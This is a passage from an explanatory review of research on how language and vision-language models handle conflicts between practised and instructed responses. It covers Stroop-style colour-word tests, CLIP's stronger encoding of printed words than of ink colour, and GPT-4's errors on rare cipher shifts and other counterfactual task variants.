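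Smaller and larger models differed greatly. Across all 54 models, conflict raised the error rate by an average of 32 percentage points more than in people. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the excess was about 4 points, and only three of the nine were worse than people. With so few large models, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 points better than people to 14 points worse, and a separate analysis found no reliable trend with size. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a limit that every transformer shares.

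The weakness also appears outside words and colours, but not in every task that calls for suppression. In the go/no-go task, the model has to respond to one colour and hold back for another. People wrongly responded 21% of the time when they should have held back, and the nine large models never did. But the human errors come largely from the rush to press a key, which the text version removes. In the flanker task, the model has to give the direction of a central arrow and ignore the arrows around it. Conflicting arrows hurt the models only slightly more than people on average, and the difference was not reliable. Among the 18 models that scored above chance when all the arrows agreed, it was much larger, at 32 points.

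Limited memory is a poor explanation for the failures in long lists. Hou and colleagues found that models scored 75% when repeating nine digits, against 33% for people. When repeating only three digits backwards, models scored 61% and people 96%. The digits stayed in view throughout, so these scores don't measure how much a model can remember. They suggest that language models copy lists easily but have difficulty when the instruction calls for something else. Ordinary text also repeats lists in their original order far more often than in reverse, so a practised response may interfere with the backward task too.

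### Whether code and written reasoning count

Patel conceded to his critics that with more training data the models "could likely handle even larger contexts reliably", as he told Dolan. He also conceded that some of the models he studied sometimes write and run a program to analyse the image, and tend to get everything right when they do. TechRadar reports the same of GPT-5 in its Thinking mode.

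He does not count extra training, or the use of code and written reasoning, as executive control. He thinks extra training would produce control specific to this task, whereas people can suppress reading without heavy practice at it. Code and written reasoning avoid the conflict instead of resolving it, as a person could by blurring their vision until they couldn't read the words.

The objection to code is reasonable if the aim is to measure suppression inside the model, because a program that reads the colour values of pixels does not process the word. The program is a good remedy for someone who only wants the correct colours, but it helps only if the model uses it, and Patel found that models did so inconsistently.

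Written reasoning is harder to dismiss, because people also talk themselves through difficult tasks. A model that writes "name the ink, not the word" before each answer still has the word in its input and must avoid giving it, so repeating the instruction could be a way of exercising control. However, recognising the conflict doesn't guarantee a right answer. In a conversation reported in PNAS Nexus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was shown ten conflicting words with no instructions. It identified the Stroop task and listed the word and colour of each item, but got three of the ten colours wrong.

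The concession about training matters more to the question of frequency, because if more practice at naming inks would cure the failure, then unequal practice explains a good part of it. The missing control system would explain at most why models need so much practice. Patel calls word reading "a heavily trained prior" in people, and says that AI is in a similar position because it has had far more training in reading words than in naming colours. Practice also helped people, since Stroop's students became faster with it. One way to separate the two explanations would be to train a model on ink naming in short lists, then test it on long lists and on unrelated conflicts such as the flanker task. Improvement on the unrelated tasks would indicate general control. Patel's team did not vary the training of any model, so their experiment cannot show how much of the collapse comes from training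 frequency.

### Putting the question inside the image

A model may fail to name the ink because it has trouble identifying the colour or because the instruction has too little effect on its response. Tests with long lists don't separate these causes, but a benchmark that changes where the instruction appears comes closer. In *What Color Is the Text?*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed vision-language models a single colour word in conflicting ink. In one version, the prompt contained the question "What color is the text?" In the other, the question appeared in black letters in the image, and the prompt only asked the model to answer the question in the picture. They later extended the tests to newer models, running the commercial ones in April and May 2026.

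All 16 models gave the printed word as their answer more often when the question was in the image. These are the rates for six of them, on the harder set of 200 images, where the two colours looked fairly similar:

| Model | Answers with the word, question in prompt | Answers with the word, question in image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 47.0% |
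| Kimi-VL-A3B | 1.0% | 67.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.0% | 78.5% |
| Qianfan-VL-8B | 11.0% | 83.5% |

None of these models exceeded 11.5% accuracy in either version. The low accuracy is mostly due to the scoring. The benchmark uses 59 colour names, including "denim" and "verdigris", and an answer of "blue" for denim counts as wrong. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the names into 11 basic colours, average accuracy with the question in the image rose from 6.3% to 38.4%. The models still gave the printed word 21.6% of the time, and vocabulary does not explain those errors.

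The most useful comparison covers only the items that a model got right when the question was in the prompt. When the question moved into the image, models answered about half of these with the printed word (51.9%, with a plausible range of 35 to 67%). They could evidently name these inks, but changing how the instruction was delivered was enough to make them give the word instead. The sample is small, with 14 to 23 items for each model and difficulty level. Qwen3-VL-8B mostly gave a wrong colour other than the printed word, which suggests that several of its earlier correct answers were lucky.

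Putting the question in the image also makes it more ambiguous, because the image then contains two pieces of text and "the text" could refer to either. A model that took it to mean the question should answer "black", which would not count as a word answer, but the ambiguity could still make models less certain of the task. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026), a study of how such models represent images internally, reports that performance on conflicting images depended strongly on the prompt.

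When Zhao and colleagues made the word harder to read by flipping it or covering a quarter of its letters, models gave it as their answer less often, though many still did so sometimes. A reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash worked out what a flipped word said and then gave that word as the ink colour. With a partly covered word, it identified the Stroop conflict in its written reasoning but still answered wrongly.

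Zhao and colleagues also tried changing the prompt on three smaller models. A warning that explained the Stroop conflict cut the share of answers in which Qwen3-VL-8B gave the written word from 44.5% to 4.0%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.5% to 3.0%, and nearly all its other answers were different wrong colours. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut word answers to 13.5% and raised accuracy to 2.5%. They conclude that such prompts mostly replace one kind of error with another. Their scoring may understate the benefit, because the same model named only 8.5% of plain colour patches correctly when it had to choose among the 59 names, but all of them when there were 11. Some of the new errors could be answers such as "blue" for denim, and scoring the warned models on the 11 basic colours would show how many.

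## Image models that encode the word more strongly than its colour

A vision-language model usually has two parts, an image encoder that turns the picture into numbers and a language model that writes the answer. The printed word could gain its advantage over the ink colour in either part. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (October 2026), Nurbüke Teker and colleagues looked for it in the encoder. They used one word per image, which avoids the problems of long lists, and found that CLIP, a widely used encoder, represents the word more strongly than its ink colour.

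### Choosing a caption by similarity

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its text. One network processes images and another processes text. Both produce an *embedding*, a list of numbers that works like an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The match between an image $I$ and a caption $T$ is the cosine of the angle between their arrows $f(I)$ and $g(T)$:

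$$s(I,T) = \frac{f(I) \cdot g(T)}{\lVert f(I) \rVert \, \lVert g(T) \rVert}.$$

In training, CLIP receives 32,768 pairs at a time and has to work out which caption belongs to which image. For image $i$ the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(I_i,T_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(I_i,T_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a learned scaling number, and a matching term covers the choice of image for each caption. This pulls true pairs together and pushes all other combinations apart. SigLIP-2, a similar model from Google, makes a separate match-or-no-match decision for every combination, as *SigLIP 2* (2025) explains.

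Neither model writes answers when used this way, so Teker and colleagues compared each image with ten captions, one for each colour, and took the caption with the highest cosine similarity as the answer. The captions had the form "The text is written in red color" when asking about the ink and "The text says RED" when asking about the word. The only instruction is therefore the wording that the ten captions share. If the text network represented each caption as the sum of a fixed vector for that wording and a vector for the colour, the wording would raise or lower all ten scores equally and would not affect the choice.

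### Results for CLIP and SigLIP-2

The main test set has ten colour words, each in ten inks, which gives 90 conflict items and 10 agreeing items. Both models got every agreeing item right. On conflict items they almost always identified the word and seldom the ink:

| Test | Right about the word | Right about the ink |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 100 images | 97.8% | 20.0% |
| SigLIP-2, 100 images | 100% | 5.6% |
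| CLIP, 23,338 images | 99.5% | 15.9% |

The largest set varied the background texture, brightness and saturation, so the result doesn't depend on one plain layout. SigLIP-2 scored below the 10% expected from guessing among ten colours, which suggests that the word influenced its choice.

The wording of the captions had some effect on CLIP. It identified the printed word correctly on 88 of the 90 conflict images and the ink colour on 18. Those counts total 106, so it got both right on at least 16 images, choosing a different colour when the wording changed. When the researchers compared the images with colour names alone, 87 were closer to the printed word and three to the ink.

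An earlier study used a CLIP with a different type of image network and got much the same result. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, report 16.7% ink answers and 81.1% word answers on white backgrounds. They also ran a useful control with no text in the image, only a coloured shape on a differently coloured background. Given bare colour names, CLIP chose the shape's colour 20.4% of the time. With captions beginning "The color of the object is", it did so 83.4% of the time. So a caption's wording can direct CLIP to one of two colours, but has far less power against a printed word. (This holds only for strong colours. When the shape was black, white or grey on a coloured background, CLIP almost never chose its colour.)

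CLIP can also recognise Teker's ten colours. It chose the right colour every time when the letters blended into the background and no word could be read. With scrambled words such as GRIV, it chose the ink colour on about 78% of 500 images, and SigLIP-2 favoured the captions naming the ink colour on 67%.

A printed word can interfere with CLIP's answer even if it doesn't mean a colour. In another control, Teker and colleagues printed the nonsense word "zarp" in all ten inks and added "zarp" to the list of possible colours. CLIP chose it every time. The scrambled words probably had little effect because none of the captions contained them, rather than because they don't mean colours. CLIP has practised a general operation, matching printed letters to the same letters in a caption, and it applies this even to a string it can hardly have seen in training.

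### Six models that write their answers

Teker and colleagues next tested six generative models, which write free text. They asked the first five, "What color is the word in this image?" On conflict items, Kosmos-2 never named the ink colour, and InstructBLIP named it 28.9% of the time. BLIP-2 mentioned both colours in 31.1% of its answers. GIT's answers were split between word and ink, with 18.9% naming neither. LLaVA named the ink colour 54.4% of the time and was the only one of the five to name it more often than the word.

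The question was deliberately ambiguous and could refer to the ink or to the colour the word names. Teker and colleagues scored the ink colour as correct, but a model that took the second meaning and answered "blue" for BLUE in red ink followed the instruction as it understood it. The figures are therefore better read as a measure of which colour each model reports by default than as a rate of overrides.

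Newer models seem to resolve the ambiguity differently. When Zhao and colleagues typed a very similar question, "What color is the text?", most of the models they tested rarely answered with the printed word. But Qwen3-VL-Plus did so on 34.5% of the harder images.

Their benchmark also includes a control that Teker's generative tests lack, in which an unrelated word such as CLOCK replaces the colour word. With the question inside the image, Qianfan-VL-8B got 9.5% of the control items right on the easier set and 2.0% of those with conflicting colour words. GPT-5.2 got 12.0% and 11.0%. Exact scoring on 59 colour names keeps all these numbers low, but Qianfan-VL-8B lost most of its correct answers when the word conflicted with the colour, while GPT-5.2 lost almost none.

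### How the wording changes Qwen2-VL's answers

For the sixth model, Qwen2-VL-7B, Teker and colleagues asked explicitly for the ink, first with two prompts and then with nine. These are the main parts of eight of them:

| Prompt | Ink answers |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image" | 88% |
| "Return only the ink color shown in the image" | 83% |
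| "What is the ink color of the text in the image?" | 60.0% |
| "name the color of the ink, not the written word" | 45% |
| "State the ink color of the letters" | 37% |
| "Ignore the written word and answer ONLY the ink color" | 31.1% |
| "Ink color only" | 24% |

The 60.0% and 31.1% figures cover only the conflict items. The other figures seem to cover all 100 images, so the ten easy items where word and colour agree may raise them a little. The prompt with the 60.0% figure is also one of the nine prompts, where its figure is 58%.

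Telling the model to ignore the word roughly halved its accuracy compared with the shorter question. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word draws attention to it. They attribute the wider range in accuracy to how specific the prompts are, but "Ink color only" is specific and had the lowest accuracy.

The full prompts fit the first suggestion better. Only two of them never use the word "word", and they scored 97% and 83%. Just one of the others scored above 60%. Most of the others ask for a "lowercase color word", which comes close to describing what is printed in the image, so the format request may have led the model to the wrong answer. This pattern comes from ten wordings and one model and needs a separate test, such as changing only "color word" to "color name".

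Mentioning the word doesn't always backfire. Zhao's warning about the Stroop conflict made a later Qwen model answer with the word much less often. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) told 13 open models to name the ink colours of two words and not to read the words. Two of the models, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, named the second ink correctly every time.

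Qwen2-VL's ink rate reached 97%, so it could evidently see the ink colour next to a legible conflicting word. Its errors with other prompts therefore come from failing to select the ink colour rather than from poor colour vision. An appendix gives the model's ink rate as 13%, which matches none of the figures above, and doesn't make clear which prompt produced it.

Many other models handle the basic conflict well. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models with two-choice questions about either the word or its colour. For 37 of 43 models, accuracy on the two questions differed by less than five percentage points. Text had a clearer advantage when a picture of one object carried the name of another. In that test, 35 of 47 models were better at reading the name than at recognising the object.

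### Comparing the codes for word and ink

To see how CLIP represents the two features, Teker and colleagues took three sets of ten images: solid colours, grey words and coloured words. Within each set they compared every image with every other and recorded the dissimilarity of the embeddings, which is one minus their cosine similarity. This gives three ten-by-ten tables, known as *representational dissimilarity matrices*. They then subtracted one table from another:

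$$\Delta\text{Word} = D_{\text{coloured words}} - D_{\text{solid colours}}$$
$$\Delta\text{Ink} = D_{\text{coloured words}} - D_{\text{grey words}}$$

The first difference measures how much adding words to the colours increases the dissimilarity between images, and the second measures the increase from adding colours to the words. In an invented example, two solid colours have a dissimilarity of 0.10, two grey words 0.20, and the same words in colour 0.22. Adding the words then increases dissimilarity by 0.12, and adding the colour increases it by 0.02. In the actual tables, adding words also produced the larger changes.

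This is weaker evidence than it looks. If we subtract the second difference from the first, the table for coloured words cancels:

$$\Delta\text{Word} - \Delta\text{Ink} = D_{\text{grey words}} - D_{\text{solid colours}}.$$

So the comparison shows only that CLIP places grey words further apart than solid colours. A more direct test would compare pairs that differ only in ink colour, such as RED in red and RED in blue, with pairs that differ only in the word.

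The *steering* experiment, which edits embeddings and checks whether the preferred caption changes, comes closer to this. Teker and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all images with red ink, whatever the word, to get a vector for red ink. They did the same for each word, whatever its ink. Following a method from *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025), they kept only the dimensions that stayed fairly constant across the images in each group. To turn red into blue, they subtracted one average from the image's embedding $E$ and added the other:

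$$E' = E - \mu_{\text{red}} + \mu_{\text{blue}}.$$

An edit succeeded if the new embedding was closer to the caption for blue than to the caption for red. The margin is the embedding's similarity to the blue caption minus its similarity to the red caption.

| What the edit changed | Success rate | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 100% | +0.093 |
| Ink | 36.7% | −0.002 |
| Both | 100% | +0.117 |

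The lengths and directions of the vectors help explain the difference. The word vectors were about twice as long as the ink vectors (6.36 against 2.99) and more distinct from one another. The ink vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, an angle of about 38 degrees. Replacing one ink vector with another therefore changes the embedding less than replacing one word vector with another.

According to an appendix, the averages came only from agreeing images, but the word and ink always match in those, so both kinds of average would be identical. The main text gives a different account, which makes more sense. The appendix also says that all embeddings had a length of one, in which case no average could be longer than one. It is therefore unclear how large the edits were relative to the images. Teker and colleagues warn that their method may underestimate colour if CLIP spreads it over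 more dimensions than the averages capture.

A generative model can name the ink even when its encoder represents the word much more strongly. LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder, did so in more than half of its answers. Hu found a possible reason in another generative model, InternVL 3.5 4B. More of its internal features responded to the word RED than to the colour red in the early layers, but the order reversed in the late layers. Hu then switched off a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that were more active when one conflict followed another. Errors on a conflict item that came after an agreeing one rose from 17.5% to 59.2%, while performance on agreeing items hardly changed. At least this model therefore has features that help it name the ink instead of the word, which is evidence against a complete lack of control.

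Researchers can also weaken reading inside CLIP itself. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) covers images such as a cat with "Goose" written over it, which CLIP labels as a goose. Suppressing the parts of the encoder that process printed text raised accuracy on such images by up to 46.9% and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary ones. This suits systems that only have to recognise objects, since those that also have to read signs would need the suppressed parts.

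### Did unequal training produce the imbalance?

Unequal training would produce a stronger code for words, just as it produced larger weights for reading in the 1990 network. However, Teker and colleagues did not count training captions or retrain a model, so their results show the imbalance but not its cause.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, searched LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images, and found printed text in 54.6% of them. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near matches. CLIP was trained on a different collection, and LAION's makers used CLIP to select their images, which favours pictures with text. In CC12M, a collection assembled without CLIP, only 6% of caption words appeared in the image.

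Lin and colleagues then showed that training data affects how strongly CLIP models respond to text, by training new models under the same settings on different selections from LAION. Models trained only on images with text were the best at matching printed words, and those trained only on images without text were the worst. A larger model trained on 100 million images without detected text gave printed words an average similarity of 0.163 to their captions, compared with 0.317 for the original CLIP.

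These experiments changed how often text appeared, but did not test ink naming or count captions that describe the colour of lettering. They also did not separate how often text appears from how useful it is for matching an image to its caption. Suppose one caption in a hundred mentions red. In a batch of 32,768, recognising red in an image narrows the choice to about 328 captions, while reading an unusual name printed in the image may narrow it to one. CLIP's training would then reward reading the name more than recognising the colour, even if colours and printed names were equally common.

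Lin and colleagues found that rarer printed words matched their captions slightly better than common ones. The usefulness of printed words would explain this better than simple repetition of each word, but the evidence is weak because rarer words also tend to be longer, and CLIP matches longer words better. A clearer test would add captions such as "the word RED in blue letters" to the training set in varying numbers, keep the amount of printed text fixed, and measure how the naming of ink colours and the ink vectors change.

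## Ciphers and other rare versions of common tasks

With images, the link between training frequency and interference remains indirect. Researchers can study it more closely in text, because some text tasks have a common version and a rare one that differ only in a detail, and web pages can be used to estimate how often people mention each. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on such pairs, and both models did much better on the common versions. As a separate effect, they also did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. GPT-4 was a leading model at the time and its scores are now outdated, but both effects reappeared in a later model trained to reason.

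### One word under two shifts

A shift cipher moves every letter of a message the same number of places forward in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. To decode it, the reader moves each letter back. In rot-13 (short for "rotate by 13") the shift is 13 places, so "well" becomes "jryy". In rot-12 it becomes "iqxx". To decode either by hand, number the letters from 1 to 26, subtract the shift, and add 26 to any result below 1:

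| Cipher | First letter | Second letter | Third and fourth letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | j: 10 − 13 + 26 = 23, w | r: 18 − 13 = 5, e | y: 25 − 13 = 12, l |
| Rot-12 | i: 9 − 12 + 26 = 23, w | q: 17 − 12 = 5, e | x: 24 − 12 = 12, l |

Anyone who can decode rot-13 can decode rot-12, because the only difference is how far each letter is shifted. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13, but when given the same sentence in rot-12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

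People use rot-13 on internet forums to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Rot-3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and rot-1 is a natural first example in a tutorial. To estimate how common each shift is, McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large collection of web text, for phrases such as "rot-13" and "Caesar cipher", then removed false matches by hand, such as a gene called ROT2. Rot-13 was about 60 times as common as rot-2 and over 100 times as common as rot-12.

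They then gave the models 100 ordinary sentences in each of the 25 possible shifts. Every prompt named the shift and included a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and 51% in rot-13, but less than 3% in any other shift. Its score on rot-2 was 2%, so the distance each letter moves can't explain the pattern.

The counts are only a rough guide to GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not released, and they include pages that mention a cipher without containing any encoded text. GPT-4 also did better on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-13, although the counts show rot-13 is by far the most common. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-4's training text had a different mix of forum posts and explanatory articles than C4 did. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) measures a model's expectations more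 directly, by asking it to name the shift behind a string of random letters. Random letters fit all shifts equally well, so any consistent preference must come from the model's prior.

### Other pairs of common and rare tasks

The same contrast appeared in tasks that have nothing to do with ciphers. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Join one letter from each word | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
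| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 x + 32: 33% | 7/5 x + 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending order: 80% | Ascending order: 82% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no special use. The same inputs give different answers under the two formulas, so McCoy and colleagues reran the test with matched answers instead of matched inputs. GPT-4 then scored 44% on the common formula and still 0% on the rare one.

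Sorting serves as a control. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions descending order only 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 had trouble with reversal only when sorting words, where the imbalance was large, so sorting backwards is not hard for it in general.

Pig Latin, a children's code, has versions at more than two levels of frequency. The speaker moves the opening consonants of each word to its end and adds "ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". Versions differ in what they add to words that begin with a vowel, such as "and". In the Pile, another collection of text, McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions of the version that produces "andway", 46 of the "anday" version, 26 of "andyay" and 8 of "andhay". GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into the most common version and 23% into a rare one.

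None of these experiments changed what a model was trained on, so the evidence is a correlation across tasks. The two versions of some tasks may also differ in difficulty. For example, language models process text in chunks of several letters, which could make a word's second letter harder to retrieve than its first. But this is unlikely to explain a fall from 76% to 3%, because GPT-4 spelled 999 out of 1,000 words correctly in a separate test.

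Rarity doesn't always prevent a model from learning the general procedure. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) added three more models to the comparison. One of them, Claude 3, decoded some rare shifts well, although its accuracy was still highest for a shift of 13.

### The same task with a less likely answer

To vary the answer while keeping the task fixed, McCoy and colleagues used three sets of sentences. The likely ones came from a news site, for example "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Replacing some words with improbable ones gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Shuffling the result gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 had to recover each sentence from an altered form:

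| Task | Likely sentences | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

All four tasks have fixed rules that work equally well on nonsense.

Rot-13 also allows an unusually clean comparison between encoding and decoding. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward gives the same result as moving 13 places back, and the two tasks are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and encoded only 21% of them. Decoding turns strings like "jryy" into ordinary English, and encoding does the reverse. Input probability had much less effect than output probability in most of the tasks.

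In a more targeted test, McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each likely sentence with a similar but implausible one, then encoded the sentence in rot-13. Both models decoded it to the original sentence more often than to the correct one. When the encoded sentence was about names that "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed". A bridge "of their owl" became a bridge "of their own", and a plan to collaborate with otters became a plan to collaborate with others.

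GPT-4 shows the same bias when counting. In one example, it correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. Across lists of up to 100 words, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in web text (0.84) than with the number's size (0.70).

### How an imperfect decoder lets the prior decide

McCoy and colleagues explain these errors with Bayes' rule. Given an input, the likeliest output is the one with the highest value of

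$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) = \frac{P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})}{P(\text{input})}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate sentence, so only the numerator affects the choice. The first term in the numerator is the *likelihood*, the probability that encoding a given sentence would produce this cipher text. The second is the *prior*, the probability of the sentence before anyone has seen the cipher text.

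If a model has learned the cipher perfectly, the likelihood is 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for all others, so the prior makes no difference. A model that has learned it imperfectly gives wrong sentences some likelihood, and can choose one of them if its prior is high enough relative to the correct sentence's.

Suppose the correct sentence is odd, with a likelihood of 0.9 and a prior of 1 in 10<sup>12</sup>. A fluent but wrong sentence has a likelihood of only 0.001 but a prior of 1 in 10<sup>8</sup>. Their products are

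$$\text{correct: } 0.9 \times 10^{-12} = 9 \times 10^{-13}$$
$$\text{wrong: } 0.001 \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-11}$$

The wrong sentence is about 11 times as probable as the correct one, although the cipher text favours the correct one by 900 to 1. The evidence adds 6.8 to the correct sentence's log-probability margin and the prior subtracts 9.2, which leaves −2.4.

More practice with the cipher would sharpen the likelihood. If the wrong sentence's likelihood fell from 0.001 to 0.00001, its product would be 10<sup>−13</sup>, and the correct sentence would be nine times as probable, with the priors unchanged. The two effects are connected because a rare task leaves the likelihood blurred, and the prior has more influence on the answer as the blur increases.

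A model that could not decode the message at all would draw its answer almost entirely from the prior. Some of GPT-4's errors on rare shifts look like this. When asked to decode a rot-10 sentence about a doctor who founded a university, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. On average, its rot-10 answers were 68.4 single-character edits away from the correct sentence, compared with 3.4 for rot-13.

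A general preference for common text doesn't explain every error. GPT-4 decoded a rot-2 sentence that began "This decision was influenced" as "This decryption was engineered", even though "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". McCoy and colleagues attribute this error to the prompt, which is about ciphers and so makes related words more likely. The equation describes the problem the model has to solve, and they don't claim that the model calculates a likelihood and a prior separately. The equation would apply to any system that learns the statistics of text, whether or not it was trained to predict the next word.

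Relying on the prior can be sensible. Most messages that people encode are ordinary sentences, so a decoder that replaces an unlikely word with a likelier one, such as "owl" with "own", will probably fix more of its own mistakes than it introduces. People do something similar. In an experiment cited by McCoy and colleagues, readers often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. But McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the ciphers, so it is unknown how much more strongly the prior affects models than people.

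### Which errors are overrides

When a model fails at a rare version of a common task, it mostly does not override the instruction by carrying out the common version. Given a rot-12 message, GPT-4 wrote an unrelated sentence about the apocalypse. Treating the message as rot-13 would have turned "iqxx" into "vdkk". When asked to apply the rare formula to 328, it answered 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2 and the Celsius formula would have given 622.4. When asked to join the second letters of seven words to spell PARTIES, it wrote PLEEGET, while the first letters would have given AMPSFMA. In these examples the model seems to lack a reliable procedure for the rare task, which may well be because it has had too little practice.

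In Pig Latin, the practised response does override the instruction in single words. In one example, the instructions called for the ending "yay", which turns "in" into "inyay" and "of" into "ofyay". GPT-4 wrote "inay" and "ofay", using the ending of a more common version. When the ending was "say", it again wrote "inay" but got "ofsay" right. Something similar may happen in sorting, because one list that GPT-4 was supposed to put in reverse alphabetical order contained the run "evergreen, exalted, flagrant", which is in normal order.

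The effect of answer probability fits the definition better. The correct rot-13 decoding is "chanted", but the model gives a more familiar word. GPT-4 could decode many ordinary sentences in this cipher, so a complete lack of skill doesn't explain the error. It still made many errors on those sentences, and some of the substitutions may have begun as a slip in one letter that the prior then turned into a real word. Distinguishing these from cases where the prior overrode a correct decoding requires seeing which letters the model decoded before it answered.

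### Base 9 and upside-down houses

A model can also fail at a rare task because it has ignored or misunderstood the instruction. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) included a check for this. They altered the rules of 11 familiar tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, a Google model. One task was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column that reaches nine carries one. In 35 + 48, for example, 5 + 8 makes thirteen, or one nine and four left over. The 4 stays in the right-hand column and the 1 carries to the next, which gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. The answer is 84, where the practised response would be 83.

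To check that a model had understood the base, Wu and colleagues asked it in a separate prompt which number comes after a given one. In base 9, 10 comes after 8. GPT-4 usually passed such checks across the 11 tasks, yet all the models did consistently worse under the altered rules. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

Part of that fall could reflect difficulty. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit to handle and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer. But all the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Base 16 has six extra digits, so if difficulty were the only cause, the models should have done worse in it than in base 11. Similarly, in the guitar chord task, GPT-4 did better with drop-D, a popular alternative tuning, than with the other altered tunings.

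Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked additions narrowed the gap, but it remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the benefit was levelling off by 16 examples. This suggests that the model needed more than a clearer instruction.

The drawing task produced a clearer override. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code that would draw an object upside down or rotated, with a straight line at the top of the picture. If the model had understood the instruction, it would move the line too. In several of their examples, the line moved correctly but the house or penguin stayed upright, so the instruction had affected the line but not the object, which had a strongly practised form. In others, such as a cake and a unicorn, GPT-4 tried to turn the object but drew it badly, which looks more like a lack of skill.

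Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules if rushed, but could get them right with enough time. They did not test people. They did give their models some opportunity to work through the problem by adding "Let's think step by step" to one version of each prompt. This usually helped, but the models still did worse under unfamiliar rules than under familiar ones.

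### Writing out the letters

When a model writes out its reasoning, readers can see whether it decoded a word correctly and then changed it. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode single seven-letter words one letter at a time, writing down each letter before the whole word. Some decoded to common words, such as "shrines", and others to nonsense, such as "xcbrouw".

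With no written steps, GPT-4 got nothing right in most shifts. Writing out the letters raised its average accuracy to 32%. It was nearly perfect when the researchers had it do the same shifting on a sequence of numbers. The number version is a kind of neutral control, because it needs the same operation but has no familiar word to compete with the answer. The match is imperfect, since the number version also doesn't require the model to know each letter's place in the alphabet.

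For two of the shifts, Prabhakar and colleagues compared the written letters with the final answer. Each row covers 100 words:

| Shift and type of word | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13, common | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rot-13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |
| Rot-4, common | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
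| Rot-4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |

Adding the columns with right answers gives 70% for common words in rot-13 and 26% for nonsense.

The second column comes closest to showing an override directly. With nonsense words in rot-4, GPT-4 wrote all the letters correctly 21 times, but in 14 of those cases it then gave a different word. With common words, it did so 7 of 26 times. Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that writes S, T, A, Z and then answers STAY. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) shows a similar error by GPT-4o. The model had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". It answered "ranker zlmqwe", decoding the second nonsense word correctly but replacing the first with an English word.

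The third column shows the benefit of the prior. In rot-13, GPT-4 wrote at least one wrong letter for 84 of the common words and still gave the right answer for 55 of them. The prior can't be the whole explanation, because the model also recovered 19 nonsense words in rot-13, compared with one in rot-4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for a cipher as common as rot-13, the model can also decode the text directly and use the result to correct faulty steps.

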